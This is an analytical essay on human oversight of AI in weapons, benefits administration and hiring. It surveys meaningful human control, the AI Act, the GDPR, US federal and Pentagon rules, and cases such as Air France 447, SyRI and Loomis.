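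Some soldiers hold this view from experience. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he doesn't want a machine to make the decision to fire. In close ground combat a soldier has to infer what people intend, for instance whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos is less worried about autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less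 to misread.

He makes two independent claims. The first is that soldiers judge messy situations better than software can. He calls software's limit structural, which is a strong claim about a technology that has improved so quickly. The second is that somebody should be responsible for a lethal decision. That could remain true even if machines made fewer mistakes, but an army that kept people in charge would then be accepting some extra deaths in order to have someone to answer for them. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the Holy See, would presumably accept that trade-off, since they think it wrong in principle for a machine to control life and death.

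### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, but engineers and officials couldn't apply it because nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

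On this view, being in the loop isn't enough, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on may not know enough to have a reason for pressing it, or may have no influence over the parts of the process that matter morally.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of moral responsibility. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia who sees someone in trouble on the street may recognise a strong reason to help and still be unable to go outside, so his decision process doesn't respond to reasons well enough. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons aren't her own. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they chose that method.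 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process by which people decide and act, and they adapt both conditions to it.

The first becomes the tracking condition. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To make this precise they borrow from Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Applied to a weapon, this gives a pair of conditionals:

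- If children were at the target, the system would register them.
- If no children were there, the system would not register any.

If the presence of children gives the commander a reason to hold fire, the system must also hold fire.

A system can give the right answers and still fail this condition. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that flags benefit claims could fail in the same way if it flagged people for moving house often, because many past fraudsters had done so, rather than for conflicts in their records. Its accuracy on past cases wouldn't reveal this, so someone would have to test it on honest claimants who move often.

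The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold him or her responsible for those effects. That person need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. If she checked properly and the system had a hidden fault, responsibility may trace to the engineers. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible.

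One person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they had little training on it. Everyone may act in good faith, yet no one both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

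This theory doesn't require a person to approve each action. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others had argued that control over a weapon requires a human decision close in time to each attack. Mark Roorda, a military lawyer, replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before deploying an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be exercised earlier and at a distance, but they doubt that following a procedure is enough, because it doesn't give a general the ability to make the required assessments. She would have to assess the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it could comply with the law of war in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether staff could switch it off in time.

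A system under meaningful human control can still do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is responding to her reasons and she is plainly culpable. The theory also leaves open whether a system should track the reasons of its designers, its operators, the legislature or someone else. Benefits software might follow the ministry's reasons and give no weight to the claimant's. In the working test, tracking is closest to setting the aims, while tracing covers understanding and accountability. The power to change a particular outcome matters less in this theory than it does to people who want an overseer for every decision.

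### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, narrow the question to what one person, the overseer, needs in order to reduce risk. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, so their answer is also one way to define the word that the joint definition leaves unexplained. They propose that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions.

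Causal power means the accountable person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power she needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, and a button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option". For software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that she can disregard a recommendation and report the problem.

Epistemic access means the accountable person knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what would happen if she stepped in. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, but she may need some social or cultural knowledge to recognise certain risks.

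A person has self-control when she can decide on any course open to her and follow through. Exhaustion, alcohol or the job itself can take this away. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails no matter how conscientious the overseer is.

An overseer has fitting intentions when she wants to reduce risk, with proper regard for the other interests at stake. A racist who oversees university admissions software and deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour might meet the other three conditions but would still make the oversight ineffective.

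Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible when she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On their account, effective oversight consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. If they are right, an employer can't make someone responsible for a system just by putting that responsibility in her job description. The conditions come in degrees, and an overseer must meet them well enough to be effective in her context. A regulator would have to set a threshold, which Sterz and colleagues don't do.

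Causal power matches the working test's condition of being able to change the outcome, and epistemic access matches its condition of understanding enough to judge. The account also explains when it would be fair to hold someone accountable, though it doesn't ensure that anybody does so. It doesn't require the overseer to set the aims, so she could meet all four of its conditions while working for aims she had no part in choosing. That may be fine for an employee, but it means that somebody else has to have the power to set them. The working test has no counterpart to the account's other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, which matter because a person can have every power over a system and still be too tired or biased to use it well.

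Accountability can also interfere with the other conditions. An overseer who expects to justify her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let doubtful outputs stand. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also warns about conflicting roles, as when a personnel manager must both correct unfairness in a hiring system and invite only the candidates it scores highest.

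Some experimental evidence supports tying responsibility to real choice. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a system that led to a drone crash felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, when they had no meaningful choice. This is evidence of how responsible people feel, not how responsible they are, but the feeling matters because the tracing condition fails if nobody sees the outcome as theirs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that employers can encourage fitting intentions by making the work satisfying and showing overseers that they contribute, though interface design cannot correct ill will.

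### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal version of this view. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both.

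Article 14 then lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues match these abilities to their own conditions roughly as follows.

| Paragraph | What overseers must be able to do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | Epistemic access |
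| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt | Epistemic access and self-control |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use it in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts safely | Causal power and self-control |

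A further duty applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

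Article 14 mainly strengthens the overseer. It protects people affected by a decision but gives them no power of their own, though Article 86 of the Act gives some of them a right to an explanation. Article 14 covers the parts of the working test about understanding and changing the outcome, but it gives overseers no say over a system's aims beyond the choice not to use it in a given case. The Act holds companies accountable through the threat of large fines, but it doesn't require the overseer to answer for anything.

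The main weakness is the word "enabled", because a provider can supply clear explanations and a working override to an office that gives its staff no time to use either. Article 26(2) partly addresses this by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them. But there is no settled way to check whether the resulting oversight works. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers are sufficiently aware of their own bias. Sterz and colleagues add that Article 14 covers understanding a system's output but not its input. This matters in a benefits office, where a wrong address in a file can lead to a wrong flag.

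None of these duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, and most would otherwise have started in August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

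### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

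This part of the GDPR protects the affected person by giving her a way to change the outcome. Other parts give her some information about how the system works and make the organisation answerable to a regulator, but she gets no say over what the system is for.

Whether Article 22 applies depends on what "solely" means. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture doesn't count. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to click "confirm". Courts have agreed. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly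 on it, even though an employee of the lender makes the final decision.

Lawyers are already applying this experience to the AI Act. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning oversight can draw on the GDPR. However, Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person obtain human intervention in her own case, while Article 14 of the AI Act governs how a system is designed before any case arises.

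### The U.S. budget office's memo

American federal agencies follow memo M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memo and doesn't appear to have issued a replacement in 2026. The memo is mostly about speeding up AI adoption, but it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effects on people's rights or safety. Brookings reports that these practices are largely the earlier memo's requirements, now applied to one category of AI instead of two.

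Under the memo, an AI use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the minimum practices by adding a reviewer, as it might hope to under the GDPR. The memo also presumes that some uses are high-impact, including deciding who gets federal benefits and detecting benefit fraud.

For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system in advance, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. It must also ensure human oversight and accountability "suitable" for the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. OMB accepts that a person can't always approve an action in advance, for example when a safety mechanism has to act immediately. People affected must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and users and the public must be able to give feedback.

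The impact assessment is unusually relevant to human agency. It must state the AI's purpose and the benefit the government agency expects over its existing process. That comparison is close to the measure of benefit that the value reading of "AI is a means" requires. Someone who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named individual must sign to accept the risk. The signature meets part of the tracing condition because it identifies a person who expects to answer for the system, but it doesn't show that this person understands the system.

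On paper, the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025) covers more of the working test than Article 14 does. It provides training for operators, an appeal for affected people and an accountable official, and it lets the public comment on the system's use but not decide its aims. But its wording is softer. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, although he must recertify the waiver every year and the agency must publish a summary. Small pilots are largely exempt, and the memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance, a deadline that passed in April 2026. An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. It must also stop using AI whose risks it can't properly mitigate, which amounts to a duty not to deploy.

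### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require them to approve each strike or use the phrase "meaningful human control". The Arms Control Association points out that neither version defines "appropriate levels". The vagueness lets the Pentagon treat a missile-defence system that must fire within seconds differently from a drone over a city, but it also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

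The directive protects the agency of commanders and operators. They choose the mission, are supposed to have interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and can deactivate the weapon. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that they must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive therefore addresses all four conditions of the working test for the people who use the weapon, but civilians near the target depend entirely on those people's judgment.

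The rule may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new text. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum as calling for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego fears that a quick revision could weaken testing and human judgment. A Senate committee has approved a defence bill that would stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

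In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes the document, which Bloomberg reporters read. The revision labels current practice "human in the loop" and describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, which would put the person on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with the revision, which describes the monitoring role as a future one. But a person's place in the loop may be only a matter of policy. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders could change that without altering the weapon.

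The Pentagon applies a strict form of the accountable-person view to AI-assisted software development. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI helped them write, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

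### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy agency has written the clearest legal test of what a human reviewer must do. Its rules cover businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, for instance on loans, housing or jobs. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a summary by a law firm, explains that they apply only to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business stays outside them if its decisions have "human involvement", which requires a reviewer who:

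1. knows how to interpret the technology's output;
2. reviews and analyses the output and weighs it with other information;
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These requirements come close to epistemic access and causal power. The second requirement is stronger than Article 14 in one respect, because the reviewer must actually do the analysis, not just be able to. The National Law Review expects fairly senior employees to do this work, since they have the authority to change decisions. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the privacy software company Sourcepoint.

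If a business doesn't meet the test, it must tell people about the technology before using it on them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These rules protect a person's understanding and, to some extent, her power over the outcome. If the business meets the test, she loses those rights and depends on the reviewer instead. That is a fair exchange if the reviewer is good, but a business that provides a poor reviewer and gets away with it leaves her worse off than one that provides none. The rules therefore give businesses an incentive to provide a poor reviewer, as does Article 22 of the GDPR. M-25-21 doesn't, because an agency must offer people a review and a chance to appeal whether or not an official was involved in the first decision.

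### Four hundred cases a day

An official who reviews benefit claims that software has flagged as possible fraud might have a quota of 400 cases in an eight-hour day. That gives her 72 seconds for each case if she never takes a break. In that time she must read why the software flagged the claim, open the file, decide whether to stop the payment and record her decision. She has had training, the screen shows the main reasons for each flag, and she may overrule any flag.

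Suppose her office had to meet each of these rules once they apply. California's rules cover businesses, not public agencies, so that row uses a hypothetical lender whose staff review loan applications at the same speed. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to benefits.

| Rule | In the office's favour | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The software explains its flags and has working override and stop functions | The provider probably passes, while the office is open to challenge over the support it owes her |
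| GDPR, Article 22 | A trained official with authority decides every case | Passes on paper, but fails if a court finds her role symbolic or the flag decisive |
| M-25-21 | Testing, training, a signed risk assessment and an appeal | Probably passes, since the memo sets no minimum time for a review |
| California | The reviewer can interpret the output and change the decision | Passes the first and third requirements, with the second in doubt |

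The office can document nearly everything in the middle column without mentioning the quota. A court that learned of the quota might well rule against the office, particularly under the GDPR, but a claimant would first have to find out how long the official spent on her file.

The review does worse on the conditions for effective oversight. The official has causal power, since she can reverse any flag. She lacks epistemic access in every case that depends on information beyond the first screen, such as a letter from an employer that explains a gap in earnings. Her self-control is doubtful by mid-afternoon, after some 300 cases. Her intentions may be good, but she has to balance them against a quota that rewards speed. Experiments on whether reviewers like her catch many errors have had mixed results so far.

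The office's paperwork could make this worse. Suppose accepting a flag takes one click, but overruling it requires a written justification that takes five minutes. If she overrules 20 flags in a day, the justifications take 100 minutes and leave 57 seconds for each of the 400 cases. If she overrules 40, she has 42 seconds for each. Every correction leaves her less time to find other mistakes, so even a conscientious reviewer has a reason to let doubtful flags stand.

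Sterz and colleagues' account also implies that she isn't morally responsible for errors she had no time to discover, although she may well get the blame. Tracing leads instead to the manager who set the quota, who is responsible if he knew that 72 seconds was too short. But he may believe that the reviewers catch the software's mistakes, while the reviewers believe that the software rarely makes any. In that case, it may be that nobody meets the tracing condition, even though a person approved every decision.

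More staff would help. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one official can do 48 a day, so the office needs nine people for 400 cases. The office could also let her spend more time on the hard cases. If 350 of the flags are plainly right or plainly wrong and she can settle each in 30 seconds, she has about six minutes for each of the other 50. This works only if she can recognise the easy cases in that time, so a second official would need to review a sample of them in full.

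## The view that agency depends on institutions

The official who reviews 400 flagged claims a day may overrule any of them, but other people chose the software, decided how suspicious a claim must look to be flagged, set her quota and wrote the rules for appeals. Many sociologists and legal scholars believe these earlier choices largely determine what happens to a claimant. They think that having a person review claims, or training her better, achieves little unless claimants and the public also gain some control over the people who make those choices. They take the word "socio-technical" in the joint definition more literally than those who focus mainly on the overseer.

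### Why "tool" is an incomplete description

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner rejected the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society simply adapts. He also thought the usual alternative, that only the social and economic system around a machine matters, went too far, because people who believe it never examine the machine.

One of Winner's examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, although the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. In Winner's account, university research, invention and profit had reinforced one another for decades in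 a pattern that favoured big growers, but he found no plot against farm workers.

The harvester was a tool to its driver, who could presumably stop it whenever he liked, but his control gave the pickers and small growers no say. The choices that affected them came earlier. Winner divides such choices into whether to adopt a technology at all and which features to give it. He thinks people have the most freedom the first time they choose, before money, equipment and habit lock in the result.

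His more famous example supports the argument less well than the harvester does, because it depends on someone's motives. He reported that the planner Robert Moses had low bridges built over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that the rules already barred buses from the parkways.

Gry Hasselbalch, whose *Data Ethics of Power* supplied some of the joint definition's wording, applies similar reasoning to data. She argues that data systems are infrastructures that distribute power, and that designers, lawmakers and the wider culture all influence who gets it. She asks whose interests in data a design serves. In the benefits office, the ministry wants to find overpayments and the claimant wants to prove that she is entitled to her money. If the database records every change of address but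 has no field for an employer's letter, the design favors the ministry before the software flags anyone. Hasselbalch calls for a "human-centric distribution of power", which requires more than a usable override button, though the phrase doesn't specify how much power each party should have.

Calling the software a "tool" is accurate but incomplete, because the word describes the relation between an object and the person using it. The claimant isn't using the software, and the important question for her is whose tool it is.

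### The work behind the label

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025) objects to the term "human-centred". She defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to perform some human cognitive labour. An abacus can qualify, and so can an alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-uppers" who woke factory workers by tapping on their windows. On this definition AI always involves human cognition, so calling one kind of AI "human-centred" adds nothing and may distract from the people whose thinking makes it work.

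Guest sorts these relationships by their effect on people. Enhancement builds skill and is beneficial, replacement leaves skill unaffected and is neutral, and displacement removes skill and is harmful. The same device can fall into different categories depending on who uses it. An adult who can already add loses no skill by using a calculator, but a child who has never learned to add may use it to avoid learning. The 2024 definition favours enhancing human capabilities over replacing them. If Guest is right, the experts identified the wrong danger, because the harm comes from losing skill, and replacement can be harmless.

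She also borrows an anthropological distinction between tools, which individuals or small groups make for particular occasions, and technology, which comes out of large systems of extraction, production and distribution. A chatbot is technology in this sense. Its user doesn't see the workers who labelled its training data. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. Such workers are not the overseer, the user or the affected person, and they may not belong to the public whose government regulates the product.

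Guest's claim that AI can only be human-centred follows largely from her broad definition. Policymakers use "human-centred" to say who should benefit from AI and control it, and AI systems differ in who does. Her warning about hidden labour doesn't depend on her definition. A company could meet every clause of the joint U.S.–EU definition for its customers and still give its data workers no agency.

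### A crash and who took the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if the operator had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Her examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447.

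On 1 June 2009 the flight was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. In an Airbus A330, the pilots' controls send signals to computers, which move the aircraft's control surfaces. In the usual mode, Normal Law, the computers block any command that would cause a stall, when the wings meet the air too steeply and lose lift. That night, ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without valid readings, and the plane changed to Alternate Law, which puts the pilots in control and removes the protection against stalling.

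One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on his stick, and soon a synthetic voice announced a stall. The remedy is to point the nose down, but he kept pulling. His colleague tried to take over and pushed forward. The controls gave neither man any physical sign of what the other was doing. When the angle between the wings and the airflow reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea about four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing everyone on board.

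French investigators listed several causes, including the sensors, the aircraft's feedback, training and the crew's responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. Under certification rules, an autopilot counted as working properly if it gave the pilots a set amount of time to take over. By that standard the autopilot hadn't failed, so the crew was the only part of the system that could have failed.

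A French court has since taken a view closer to hers. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible" and convicted both of involuntary manslaughter, according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). It held that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines properly, and that Air France had not trained its crews for it. The pilots could not make up in four minutes for Air France's decision not to provide high-altitude training. The airline's representative had told the court that it could have provided the training but sincerely believed it unnecessary, according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*.

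The ruling isn't final. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) announces an appeal to France's highest court and notes that the judgment contradicts both the 2023 acquittal and an earlier dismissal by investigating judges. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reports that analysts didn't expect the ruling to change regulators' view of the accident.

### Rules that can protect a bad system

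The policy scholar Ben Green argues that by requiring human oversight, governments can set up the misplaced blame Elish describes before any accident happens. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies. He thinks the evidence shows that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The reasons can be ordinary, and the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on overseers who have tight schedules and many cases to review. If he is right, a rule requiring oversight not only fails but also makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseers.

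One of his cases is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis complained that a Wisconsin judge, when sentencing him, had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose method is secret. The state's supreme court allowed such scores if judges received a written warning about the scores' limits and did not let the scores determine the sentence. The court thus accepted a disputed program partly because judges kept their discretion, although nobody had shown that judges could recognise a wrong score.

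In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after face recognition software wrongly matched him to security footage. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, which shifted the blame from the department to its detectives. The work was sloppy, but the department had also chosen to give detectives software that produced false matches.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce empirical evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

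Suppose the benefits ministry ran such a test by planting known errors among its flags, and that 40 of each day's 400 flags are wrong. If officials with 72 seconds per case catch a quarter of the errors, 30 people a day wrongly lose their payments. If officials with ten minutes per case catch three-quarters, only 10 people a day wrongly lose them, but the office needs nine officials instead of one. These numbers are invented, but a ministry that had to publish real figures would have to defend the quota openly. It should also publish the error rate of its existing procedure. If caseworkers without the software wrongly stop even more payments, a long approval process harms claimants too.

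### Deciding what the person is for

Officials often assume that people and machines have complementary strengths and that combining them gets the best from both. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls this the MABA-MABA approach, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". It argues that the combination has problems of its own, and that lawmakers should regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system instead of just inserting a person. Lawmakers would first have to say what the person is there to do. The paper lists nine possible roles, which might look like this in the benefits office:

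| Role | What the official would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch wrong flags |
| Resilience | Stop the software in an emergency and keep payments going |
| Justificatory | Make the decision legitimate by giving reasons for it |
| Dignitary | Ensure that a human being considers the claimant's case |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision |
| Stand-in | Show that the ministry has done something about the risks |
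| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job that automation would otherwise remove |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the system |

An official needs time and the full file to correct errors, and patience and a telephone to help claimants. A quota of 400 cases prevents her from slowing decisions down at all. If the ministry wants her only as a stand-in, her presence is enough, whatever errors she catches. If it holds her accountable without letting her correct anything, it has created a moral crumple zone, in which she takes the blame for errors she had no power to fix.

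Engineers also limit the person's role when they design how person and machine interact. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the theory of computation to distinguish systems that a person only monitors, those in which she acts once at the end, and those with which she interacts repeatedly. An official with a single "approve" button can't check what result the software would have given if the address were wrong. The paper finds that failures are often outside the person's control, and it warns lawmakers against scapegoating her.

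The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and he wants institutions designed with this in mind. In a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust", he observes that democracies hold elections, divide powers and let courts review decisions rather than rely on finding trustworthy rulers. He derives six principles for overseeing AI: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited competence, accountability before courts, and transparency. The benefits office could apply some of them cheaply, for example by rotating reviewers and having two people decide the hardest cases. But a reviewer whose colleagues constantly check her work may stop using her own judgement, and the checkers can make mistakes too.

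### Four powers to build in

Claimants and caseworkers need a say before a government office buys an AI system, because consultation can change little once the office has signed a contract and retrained its staff. Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centricity in AI governance*, argue that policy papers took human-centred design from product development, where the person is a "user", and never adapted it to government. They propose adding the perspectives of communities and of society as a whole. Claimants could then object to the purpose of a fraud-detection system as well as its interface.

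Some cities already require something like this. A 2018 ordinance in Oakland, California, requires city departments to get the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology, and a citizens' commission reviews each proposal first. But the public may choose less oversight. In 2024 San Francisco voters let the police try out new surveillance technology for a year before the city approves a policy for it. Someone who values public agency has to accept that result or explain which decisions voters shouldn't make. Participation can also exclude people, since a claimant with two jobs is less likely than a vendor's lobbyist to attend a hearing.

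A decision is contestable if people can find out about it, learn the reasons for it, give their side and get it changed. A legal right doesn't guarantee this. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that the GDPR lets people demand human review but doesn't say how to judge its quality.

Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's secret formula, based on their pupils' test scores, and could dismiss those who rated badly. The district could not check the ratings. It also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's rating, because that meant rerunning the analysis and could change everyone else's. Even a sympathetic official hearing the teachers' appeals could therefore have done very little. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward, and the district then agreed not to dismiss teachers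 over ratings that the teachers could not verify. To make the ratings contestable, the district would have had to secure access to the formula and a way to recalculate them before it signed the contract.

Appeals can help only the people who file them, so an office also needs to audit its decisions for errors that nobody reports. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed to an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The settlement also bars police from arresting people solely because of a face recognition match.

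Audits work poorly if an organisation decides for itself whether an audit requirement applies to it. Since 2023, New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion, but employers judge whether their software does so. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from 18. Many of the others may not have had to publish one, but outsiders can't tell which.

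A government agency that can't stop using an AI system has little use for evidence against it. The agency needs a contract it can end without a ruinous penalty, its own copy of the data, and staff who still know the old procedure. Outsiders also need a way to challenge the system, because agencies rarely want to admit that they bought the wrong thing. In the Netherlands, civil society groups and a trade union challenged the law behind SyRI, a system that combined government databases to predict welfare fraud. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the law violated the right to private life, and the government did not appeal. Caseworkers could not have brought about this result, however well the law equipped them to review individual cases.

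### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

Defenders of the accountable overseer reply that if the vendor, the ministry, the manager and the official all contributed to a wrong decision, each can blame the others. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. A claimant who knows the name of the official who stopped her payments at least knows whom to approach first.

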